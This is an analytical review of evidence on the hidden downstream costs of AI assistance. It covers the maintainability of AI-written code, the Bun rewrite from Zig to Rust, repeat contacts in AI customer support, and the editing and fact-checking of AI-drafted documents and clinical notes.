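Two experiments have directly measured how hard AI-written code is to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes one from late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 working versions with assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and 37 without AI. The researchers then gave each of 75 other developers one of these versions at random and asked them to extend the feature without AI.

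The median developer needed 136 minutes to extend an AI-assisted version and 173 minutes to extend an unassisted one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so it includes slowdowns of up to about 22%. Automated quality scores and test coverage were very similar between the two groups.

This is the only one of these studies that timed human maintainers, but it could reliably detect only a large effect. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase, but fewer took part. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are estimates from memory. Developers who preferred working with AI wrote the AI-assisted versions, so the two sets of code came from somewhat different groups of people. Still, if AI-assisted code had taken twice as long to change, the experiment would almost certainly have shown it.

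### Agents building on agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used AI agents as the maintainers. They turned 1,377 tasks from open-source projects into chains of two pull requests:

1. The researchers deleted the contents of certain functions, and an agent rewrote them.
2. They kept the rewritten functions only if all the existing tests passed and the next task was still unsolved.
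3. An agent then tried to fix a bug or add a feature, once starting from the agent's functions and once from the original human ones.

Both starting points passed the same tests, so a difference in the last step should reflect how easy the code was to build on.

The conference abstract, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, reports that building on agent code lowered the share of tasks solved by 1 to 13 percentage points. The full paper's results are more mixed. Patel and colleagues compared four models on four benchmarks. Building on agent code lowered the success rate in 12 of the 16 comparisons, made no difference in one and raised it in three. Some comparisons included very few tasks. One benchmark had only 16 that could be compared across all four models, so a single task changed the result by six percentage points.

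Adding up the published rates over the 406 tasks that all four models have in common gives a steadier picture:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

If a developer needs two hours to finish a task that an agent has failed, six extra failures per 100 tasks would add about seven minutes to the average later change.

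Part of the gap may come from the study's design. The descriptions and tests for the second task were written for the human code, which gives that code an advantage. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen the original functions, or even the later fix, in training. Each model had only one attempt per task and starting point, so luck decided some of the results. In the 454 cases where the two starting points led to different outcomes, the agent's code did better 36% of the time.

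Patel and colleagues also looked for what made the agent code harder to build on. Standard measures of the rewritten functions' complexity and length did not predict which version would fail. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, the original might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty one. When only one version worked, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high if the agent had made such a change (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). If this holds more widely, complexity scores like those in the Cursor study miss some of what makes code hard to change.

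### How the two experiments differ

| | Borg and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the AI code | Developers using the assistants of late 2024 | Agents working alone |
| Program | One small Java application | Dozens of open-source projects |
| Who made the later change | Other developers, without AI | An agent using the same model |
| Measure | Minutes to finish | Share of tasks solved |
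| Result | No clear difference | Up to about 10 points fewer solved overall |

The results don't contradict each other, since Borg's experiment was too small to rule out a modest slowdown. But there are reasons to expect agents to have more trouble. Borg's developers could correct the AI's output before handing it over, and may have removed some of the odd error handling that Patel's agents left in. A human maintainer may also notice that a function behaves strangely and work around it, while an agent may build on it without noticing.

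Neither experiment tested a person changing code that an agent wrote alone. Patel and colleagues left this case out because it would have required recruiting a large number of developers. The experiments also could not detect whether developers who use AI lose their understanding of their own programs. Borg's second group had never seen the code before, whether or not AI had helped to write it. An experiment could detect this loss only if the original developers came back months later to change their code.

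### When AI does the maintenance

AI may also make later changes easier, which would shrink the technical debt in both human and AI code. An agent that merges the shop's three copies of the discount rule in two minutes removes most of the extra work of maintaining them. Some of the developers Jahan and colleagues surveyed said AI helped them reorganise code and make it easier to maintain.

One example is the complete rewrite of Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript. By 2026, Bun had grown to 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of worrying about crashes. Rust, another language, has a compiler that rules out many memory errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000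 at list prices.

Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a full year to do this by hand. At the $80 an hour used in earlier examples, $165,000 would pay one engineer for about a year, so the money saved depends on the size of that team. The saving in calendar time is clearer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because one group rebuilds the old program while another keeps adding features to it, and the new version has to catch up. A nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this problem because the old program hardly has time to change.

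Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025. Sumner also made the estimate that the port would have taken a year by hand. Companies are less likely to publicise a rewrite that failed. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the port took far less human work than it would have by hand.

### Why cheap rewriting depends on tests

Bun was unusually well suited to this. Its test suite had about a million individual checks, and the tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. An agent could therefore find many of its own mistakes without asking anyone. This mattered because the port covered nearly 49,000 lines of the old program per day, far more than one supervisor could read closely.

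Without such tests, someone has to work out what the code should do. Suppose one of the shop's three discount rules rounds prices down and the other two round up. An agent can merge them in minutes, but nothing in the code shows whether the difference was a mistake or was promised to certain customers. Finding out takes as long as it did before AI. Fast rewriting reduces the burden of technical debt only where tests can show that the program's behaviour stays the same, or where people no longer need the old behaviour.

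A test suite also has to be thorough. In the first step of Patel's experiment, a small-scale rewrite, the agents' functions passed every existing test, but some handled errors differently from the originals. An AI judge attributed about a fifth of the later failures it examined to such changes. A machine-checked proof can cover inputs that the tests miss, but someone still has to specify what the program should do.

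A rewrite can also carry technical debt into the new program. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of Bun's commits by the blogger kiriz, lists more than 14,000 places still marked "unsafe" late in the port, where the compiler's memory guarantees don't fully apply. Awkward design can survive a rewrite because tests of behaviour don't detect it. A rewrite may also worsen the loss of understanding, because the people who knew Bun's old code now have to maintain half a million lines that none of them wrote. How much of their knowledge still applies depends on how closely the new code follows the old.

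So far, the new version seems to work. It has been part of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, since 17 June 2026, and a month later Willison judged that it was running on millions of devices. That is good evidence that the port preserved what users need, but it is of little use for judging maintenance. A better test would be to compare how long Bun's developers take to fix a typical bug now with how long they took in the Zig version.

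## Customer support and cases that come back

When code is bad, someone on the team eventually has to deal with it. A customer who gets a bad answer can come back, which makes more work for support staff, or give up, which makes none. Whether a support centre's figures mean anything depends on which of these four things they count:

- *A case closed.* The conversation has ended, or someone has marked it as finished.
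- *A case kept away from staff.* A bot handled the whole conversation. Companies call this automation, containment or deflection.
- *A problem solved at first contact.* The customer got a working answer without having to ask again.
- *A problem that stays solved.* The answer still holds weeks later, for example because the promised refund arrived.

The usual proxy for the last two is the repeat-contact rate, the share of conversations after which the customer returns with the same problem within a few days.

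### What happens to 1,000 contacts

Suppose 1,000 customers contact an online shop, where a bot answers first. All the conversations end, so all count as closed. The bot handles 600 of them without staff. In total, 720 customers get a working answer the first time, but the problem recurs for 80 of them, so 640 problems stay solved. Of the 360 customers whose problems don't stay solved, 300 come back and 60 give up.

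The shop could report a success rate of 100%, 60%, 72% or 64%. Its repeat-contact rate of 30% suggests that 70% of problems stayed solved, but that 70% includes the 60 people who gave up, because the rate doesn't distinguish them from satisfied customers.

Before the shop had a bot, staff handled every contact, and each took eight minutes on average. A manager might multiply 600 by eight and report a saving of 4,800 minutes. Each step in the table makes that estimate more realistic.

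| Added to the calculation | Minutes saved |
|---|---|
| The bot handles 600 contacts, valued at eight minutes each | 4,800 |
| Those were the easy ones, which took staff only five minutes each | 3,000 |
| Staff need an extra minute for each of the other 400, to read the bot's conversation and calm the customer | 2,600 |
| 100 more customers return than before the bot, and staff spend 10 minutes on each | 1,600 |

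The shop saves a third of what the manager reported. The average first contact that reaches staff now takes 13.5 minutes instead of eight, but only one of those extra minutes is new work. The average rose by the other 4.5 minutes because the easy cases no longer reach staff.

An assistant can offer to connect customers to staff much less often while the rate of actual handovers hardly changes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test of a new version of an assistant on about 2,700 users. The share of replies that offered to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, but the rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%.

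### An early assistant for support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the best-known study of AI in customer support, but it covers a tool that is now several generations old. Economists have also used the study in growth forecasts. It followed 5,172 support workers for a large company that sells software to small American businesses. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions in chats that took about 40 minutes each. The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further trained on the company's past chats. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and workers could ignore it.

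The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Its budget limited the number of users, and only two people ran the training sessions, so workers on the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare the 1,636 workers who eventually got access with workers who didn't have the assistant. Managers chose who went first and might have favoured their best people. But a check that used the date a worker's team first got access, instead of the worker's own date, gave a larger effect on problems solved per hour.

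| Measure | Before AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Share of chats solved | 82% | +1.3 points, possibly due to chance |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | −0.1, effectively no change |
| Chats in which the customer asked for a manager | about 6% | down by almost a quarter |

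The main measure multiplies chats per hour by the share of chats solved, so workers couldn't raise it just by ending chats sooner.

The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth showed no clear gain, and their solution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Similarly, workers in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no gain.

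These checks cover some later costs, but not refunds or work for other departments. The company's algorithm used the text of a chat and the customer's later contacts to determine whether the chat had solved the problem, so repeat contacts could lower the score. A customer who gave up made no later contact, so the algorithm may have counted that problem as solved. Requests for a manager are a sign of cases moving up to more expensive staff, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on actual handovers.

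The measures also leave out a possible saving from lower turnover. Among workers with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. This result is less certain than the others because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay. The paper cites industry estimates that replacing an American support worker costs $10,000 to $20,000.

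### Repeat contacts at Alibaba

Two 2024 trials at Taobao, the main marketplace of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, measured repeat contacts directly. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which 5,940 fairly new support workers handled returns, refunds and similar problems by chat. For four weeks, about half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution.

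Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds, and slightly raised customer ratings. Customers came back within three days after 38% of chats, and the assistant didn't change this. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a change of more than about half a percentage point. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer customers stayed the same, so the assistant could improve the conversation without improving the outcome. Workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, which helps explain the small average effects.

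The best-rated fifth of workers did worse with the assistant. Their chats didn't get clearly shorter, their ratings fell, and their repeat-contact rate rose by 0.9 percentage points. That is nine more repeat contacts per 1,000 chats, which add about 70 minutes of chat time. The average saving across all workers was 85 minutes per 1,000 chats. The best-rated workers spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, and most of the extra repeat contacts came within 10 minutes. These results and those for skilled workers in Brynjolfsson's study are a good reason to check repeat contacts separately for the best staff.

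In the second trial, an AI system answered customers itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report on 647 workers in August 2024. Just under half of them supervised the AI on standardised problems, which made up about 6% of all chats, and handled the rest themselves. The other workers handled all their chats without the AI. Staff took over from the AI in 65% of the chats it started. The table compares chats with each kind of outcome to similar chats that people handled from the beginning.

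| What happened | Share of AI chats | Chat time | Repeat contacts within seven days | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points, possibly due to chance | −0.52 |
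| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |

The chat times here differ from those in the paper because the paper reports changes in the logarithm of chat time as percentages. A change of −0.646 in the logarithm is a fall of 48%, not 65%.

The table probably exaggerates the contrast between a smooth chat and a failed one, because easy problems tend to end up in the first row and difficult ones in the last. In a fairer test that includes all the standardised chats, however they turned out, chat time fell by about 15%. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 points in the main analysis, which could be due to chance, and by 2.5 points in an hour-by-hour analysis, which probably isn't.

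The hourly analysis allows a rough estimate of how much time the repeat contacts took. If these chats normally take 7.7 minutes, the average for all chats in the trial, the AI saved about 1,000 minutes per 1,000 chats. The 25 extra contacts took up about 190 of those minutes, or almost a fifth.

The AI also seems to have helped with chats it didn't handle. Workers who supervised it finished their other chats 1.8% faster and got better ratings for them, apparently because they switched between customers less. These other chats made up 94% of the total, so they contributed more to the total saving than the AI's chats did.

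Chat time is only a rough measure of working time because Taobao's workers handle about three chats at once. Both trials also randomly assigned workers rather than customers, so a customer who comes back may reach a worker in the other group, and the time that worker spends is then counted against the wrong group. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by assigning customers at random and having the same staff take over difficult cases from both groups.

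### A newer bot against an older one

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports the most favourable result so far. Its eight-day test randomly assigned customers to either a new AI agent or the scripted bot it was meant to replace, and covered about 35,000 conversations.

| Measure | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations handled without staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
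| Repeat contacts within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contacts within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contacts within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |

Staff time per customer fell by 30%, so automation can save staff a lot of time while also reducing repeat contacts. The difference in repeat contacts shrank from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five, so some customers of the new system probably came back later rather than not at all. A study that stopped after two days would have overstated the improvement. The scripted bot already handled most conversations, so the comparison also doesn't show how the AI agent would perform against people.

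### Companies that changed their plans

Press reports often present Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, as having tried AI support and abandoned it. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the total, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna claimed that the AI was doing the work of 700 support workers, Gizmodo reports. If 700 workers had handled all 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would have had to handle about 20 an hour. Workers in the second Taobao trial spent about four minutes of active time on each chat, which allows at most about 15 an hour. Klarna's conversations may have been shorter, or the 700 may not refer to all of them. Either way, the claim covers only work kept away from staff, so it doesn't show how many problems stayed solved.

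In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna began testing the use of remote workers who could log in when needed. The company had never stopped using human support, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand support workers it still used through outside firms.

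Klarna didn't give up automation either. Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* quotes a company statement calling the pilot "not a step back from automation". By early 2026, according to Sacra, Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time workers. That lasting saving is the company's own claim, and "lower quality" was its chief executive's judgement. Automation may have both saved staff time and made service worse, but we can't tell from either statement how much of the saved time was spent on repeat contacts.

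In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, but it later reversed the decision. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The Finance Sector Union disagreed, and in its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members describe rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders having to answer calls.

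The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. The bank told HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It admitted a mistake about staffing, but not that the bot gave poor answers. Calls could have risen because customers were coming back or for reasons unrelated to the bot.

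Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week seems too small to justify 45 job cuts. At 10 minutes each, those calls take 333 hours, or about nine people's work in a 38-hour week. Breaks and waiting between calls would raise that number, but hardly to 45. It would be lower if the bot mostly took over short, simple calls.

### Who pays when a customer gives up

In the example of 1,000 contacts, 60 customers gave up. If they had come back, and each had taken 10 minutes to handle, the shop's saving would have fallen from 1,600 minutes to 1,000. A company can therefore save money by being hard to deal with, unless customers take their business elsewhere or a court holds it liable for a wrong answer. Customers who give up lose the time they have already spent and perhaps the refund.

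Giving up could explain one of the odder results at Taobao. When the AI finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to return, but those who left a rating gave it almost a full point less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's way of communicating. It may also be that some customers still had a problem and saw no point in asking again. Repeat contacts and ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, but other records could:

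- *What happened to the problem.* The shop's own systems show whether it paid the refund or whether the customer managed to log in.
- *How the chat ended.* A customer who confirms that the answer worked is different from one who asks for a person twice and leaves.
- *Contacts elsewhere.* Someone who gives up on the chat may phone, dispute the payment with their bank or complain to a regulator.
- *Later purchases.* Customers who gave up may buy less or close their accounts.

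Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed more than 1.1 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and estimate that using AI to write a complaint raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points. If the wording of a complaint affects the outcome, some customers who give up after a refusal probably had a good case. Regulators' records miss most customers who give up, because regulators only hear from people who persist.

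The most direct method is to contact a random sample of the customers who didn't return and ask whether their problem is solved. In the example, 60 of the 700 customers who didn't return (8.6%) had given up. Calling 200 of the 700 would estimate that share to within about four percentage points, if nearly everyone answered. The calls would take about 17 hours at five minutes each.

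## Drafting documents and the time of those who edit and read them

Faulty code eventually fails, and a customer with a bad answer may come back. A bad document can circulate for months without anyone telling its writer. The time it takes has four parts:

- *Drafting* means producing the first full version.
- *Editing* means improving the wording and structure and fitting the text to its purpose.
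- *Fact-checking* means comparing what the text states with its sources.
- *Reading* takes up the time of everyone who receives the document.

AI mainly shortens the first part and can lengthen the other three. Suppose an employee writes a report for eight colleagues. The report would be 800 words without AI, but it grows to 1,200 with AI.

| Minutes spent on | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
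| Drafting | 60 | 5 |
| Editing | 15 | 20 |
| Fact-checking | 10 | 25 |
| Reading, eight people | 32 | 48 |
| **Total** | **117** | **98** |

The writer saves 35 minutes, but the eight readers lose a total of 16. With 18 readers, the report would take slightly more time overall than one written by hand.

Editing an AI draft can take longer because the writer first has to work out what it means. Fact-checking also takes longer because the writer has to trace every claim afterwards, whereas people who write from sources check many facts as they write and remember where each one came from. Readers have more text to get through, and those who don't trust it may check it again.

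Errors are also harder to notice in fluent text. Editors used to be able to take a muddled paragraph as a sign that the writer hadn't understood the subject, but AI can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small test in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies to patients as more readable and more empathetic than doctors' replies, but no more accurate. The Boston Consulting Group experiment also produced recommendations that were coherent but wrong.

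### A writing experiment without fact-checking

The best-known trial of AI writing measured drafting well but left out most of the other work on a document. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, in January and February 2023. Before the second task, a randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Participants could earn bonuses of up to $14 for good work. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

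The group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and the group with it took 11 minutes less. ChatGPT raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations, or 18%. People who had done badly on the first task improved most, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved about 10 minutes.

A third of the participants reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. Those who reported editing were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and most of their changes were superficial. Longer editing didn't lead to higher grades, and unedited ChatGPT answers scored as well as the participants' versions.

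The tasks didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang had considered requiring factual accuracy, but thought that fact-checking open-ended research tasks would be too expensive. An employer who wants to rely on such texts would have to pay for that checking. Nobody had to act on the finished texts, so the trial couldn't show whether they would cause problems later. If fact-checking had added 11 minutes per text, or if 11 readers had each lost a minute, the time saved would have disappeared.

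The higher grades are still evidence that AI text doesn't always burden its readers. Readers in the same occupation preferred it for generic writing in which few facts matter. That may not hold for writing that depends on knowledge of a particular business. In the follow-up survey two weeks later, about a third of the people who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it didn't know their customers or products.

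### Notes from medical consultations

The evidence is better in medicine, because electronic records log how long clinicians spend on each note. AI scribes record a consultation and draft the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. The logged time therefore includes writing, editing and any checking the clinician does in the note.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to their usual practice for two months. Physicians given a scribe called Nabla reduced their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval: 1.8% to 17.2%). With Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the reduction was 1.7% and could be due to chance. The confidence intervals for the two scribes overlap widely, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla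 is the better product.

The time savings per note look small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time to write a note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and 18 seconds in the control group. The 23-second difference would save less than eight minutes on a day with 20 patients.

But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it made no difference to the other notes, it saved about 78 seconds each time they used it. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a similar figure in one hospital's emergency department, 73 seconds per patient, but that study did not assign the scribe at random.

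A second trial found a larger saving. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) covers 66 clinicians in the University of Wisconsin's health system, all of whom eventually got a scribe, with start dates assigned at random. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribes reduced time spent on notes by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes (interval 10 to 33).

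The result for work outside normal hours is much weaker. The first estimate was a saving of 30 minutes a day. When Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3% of observations, it fell to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. They trace the extreme values to scaling the data to an eight-hour working day, which counts half an hour of evening work after a two-hour clinic as two hours. Removing outliers hardly changed the saving on notes.

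Both trials used scribes from 2024 and 2025. In a later non-randomised study at five American institutions, Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with others who didn't. According to the summary in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight scheduled patient hours, but only 13.4 minutes less in the record system as a whole. The gap may be due to chance, or some of the time saved on notes may have gone into other work in the same system.

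Clinicians in both trials also reported less exhaustion. In a statement from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, Rotenstein's co-author Rebecca Mishuris doubts that such modest time savings can fully explain the relief. Talking to a patient without typing may be less tiring even if the day is just as long.

### Errors in the notes

UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often missing information or wrong pronouns. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, counted such inaccuracies at another Californian hospital system, UC Davis Health. Physicians in a pilot there in July and August 2024 assessed 356 of their own AI drafts and rated each problem by the harm it might do if nobody corrected it.

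| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts | Share with a serious risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Something important missing | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented content | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real content included or attributed wrongly | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

In total, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained a serious error. One told the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Omissions were more common than invented content, but a smaller share of them were serious.

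Newer systems may invent less but still leave out as much. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Pro in which two of 100 clinical summaries contained invented content and 25 left something out. Omissions are also the hardest errors for an editor to catch. *For the record*, a review of such systems, points out that the editor has to notice what is missing rather than correct what is there. A physician who was in the room may remember what the note omits, but someone else reading it a month later has no memory of the visit to rely on.

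The 5.3% is the share of drafts that contained a serious error before correction. Taylor and colleagues didn't measure how many errors remained after editing, but they had editing records for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of these unchanged. If those drafts were as likely as any others to contain a serious error, about 0.8% of all notes entered the record unedited and with a serious error. The actual share of final notes with a serious error could be lower, because physicians may have left a draft unchanged after finding nothing wrong, or higher, because people can edit a note and still miss the error.

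If the 0.8% figure is right and notes written by hand never contained such errors, each error would have to take 78 ÷ 0.008 = 9,750 seconds of work, or about 2.7 hours, to cancel out the 78 seconds saved per note. Handwritten notes do contain errors, so the break-even time is higher. A calculation in working hours leaves out the harm to a patient who takes the wrong dose.

Fixing errors accounts for only some of the editing. Two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problems, yet physicians changed 85% of the notes for which there were records. The ear, nose and throat specialists found nothing wrong in the 26 drafts they assessed, but changed a median of 34% of the words in their notes, compared with 8% in family practice. Some of these changes must have been ordinary editing to make the notes read the way the specialists wanted.

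Simulation results on how long this takes are mixed. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that the share of a simulated visit spent on documentation fell by 69% with a scribe, but the visits were not clearly shorter. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, while UCLA's control group wrote entire notes in about four minutes. Notes and measurements differ between settings, but if clinicians edited that thoroughly in practice, scribes would hardly save any time. In practice, clinicians may edit faster because they know the patient or because they check less.

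### Draft replies to patients

Some record systems now also offer clinicians draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and edited almost all the ones they used before sending them. The drafts were usually longer than what clinicians wrote themselves, so both clinicians and patients had more to read. Many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

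*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch-speaking hospital sent over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, but only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the suggested text.

One patient with a stomach infection asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft recommended waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, when the virus should be gone. The clinician saw that the sample was for a gut inflammation test, advised four weeks instead, and explained what would happen if the result was high. The draft was polite and plausible, but the clinician had to write a new answer.

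If clinicians read every draft, the useful ones have to save more time than it takes to read them all. Suppose reading a draft takes 20 seconds and one draft in four is useful. Each useful draft then has to save more than 80 seconds of writing for the clinician to gain any time. Patients' questions vary much more than the form of a clinical note, and the answer often depends on something that isn't in the message. This probably explains why scribes have shown clearer savings than draft replies.

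### Workslop

Clinicians have a reason to check their notes because they have to sign them, but an office worker who sends round a slide deck may have less reason to check it. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab popularised the term *workslop* for the result, AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help the recipient with the task.

They surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took up an average of one hour and 56 minutes. More than half admitted that at least some of the work they sent was workslop. As Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, explains, the researchers combined the reported time with respondents' salaries to get a cost of $186 a month.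 BetterUp applies this to the 40% affected in a company of 10,000:

10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million a year

The step from hours to dollars is hard to follow. Collins (2025) writes in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* that the questionnaire asked how much time people had spent on workslop in the past month, not per incident. If one hour and 56 minutes is a monthly total, $186 implies pay of $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year, far more than a typical desk worker earns. If it is the time per incident, someone earning $40 an hour would need 2.4 incidents a month to reach $186, and the estimate would depend on people remembering both how often they got workslop and how long each piece took.

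Memory is a poor guide to time spent on documents. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported that their scribe saved them hours of evening and weekend work per week, while record-system logs for the heaviest users showed 13.6 minutes a day saved on notes. The two figures measure slightly different things, but clinicians do this work every day, and a month of assorted emails and slides is harder to recall. Workday's survey on rework also relies on memory.

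Collins's more basic objection is that colleagues also sent each other bad memos before AI. The survey had no questions about the time people spend on poor human work, or about AI-generated work that helped them. Some people who sent workslop would have sent something just as useless without AI, and taken longer to write it.

Another BetterUp article contains a figure that bears on this. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, the average incident takes one hour and 51 minutes, "about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves". There are two ways to read this:

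- *The comparison is with the sender's own time.* The sender has then passed on about 91 minutes of work to a colleague who needs 111. The company loses 20 minutes, plus whatever the sender spent on the AI version.
- *The comparison is with a human-made version of the same document.* Dealing with the AI version then adds 20 minutes for the recipient, and the sender may have saved more than that.

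Either way, the added time per incident is much closer to 20 minutes than to 111. At 20 minutes, the cost is about $1.6 million rather than $8.9 million, before subtracting any savings for senders. The larger number is a reasonable estimate of how much work recipients do, if they remember it correctly, but not of how much work AI adds.

Jeff Hancock, who led the research at Stanford, responds to the point about bad human work by arguing that even sloppy work used to require some effort, which limited how much one person could produce, according to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*. Noy and Zhang made the related point in their paper that a piece of writing used to be a sign that someone had put thought into it, and that it may lose that value once anyone can generate it. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern the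 number of useless documents, which this survey didn't compare with the number before AI. A company could check by counting the documents its staff sent before and after they got AI, and asking recipients to rate a sample without telling them which period each document came from.

Readers who suspect AI may also distrust good work. Tangermann's *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (2026) reports on experiments in which supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had. A supervisor who distrusts a sound report may waste time checking it. This distrust also gives employees a reason to hide their AI use, which makes it harder for readers to know which documents need a closer look.

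### When a faster draft saves time overall

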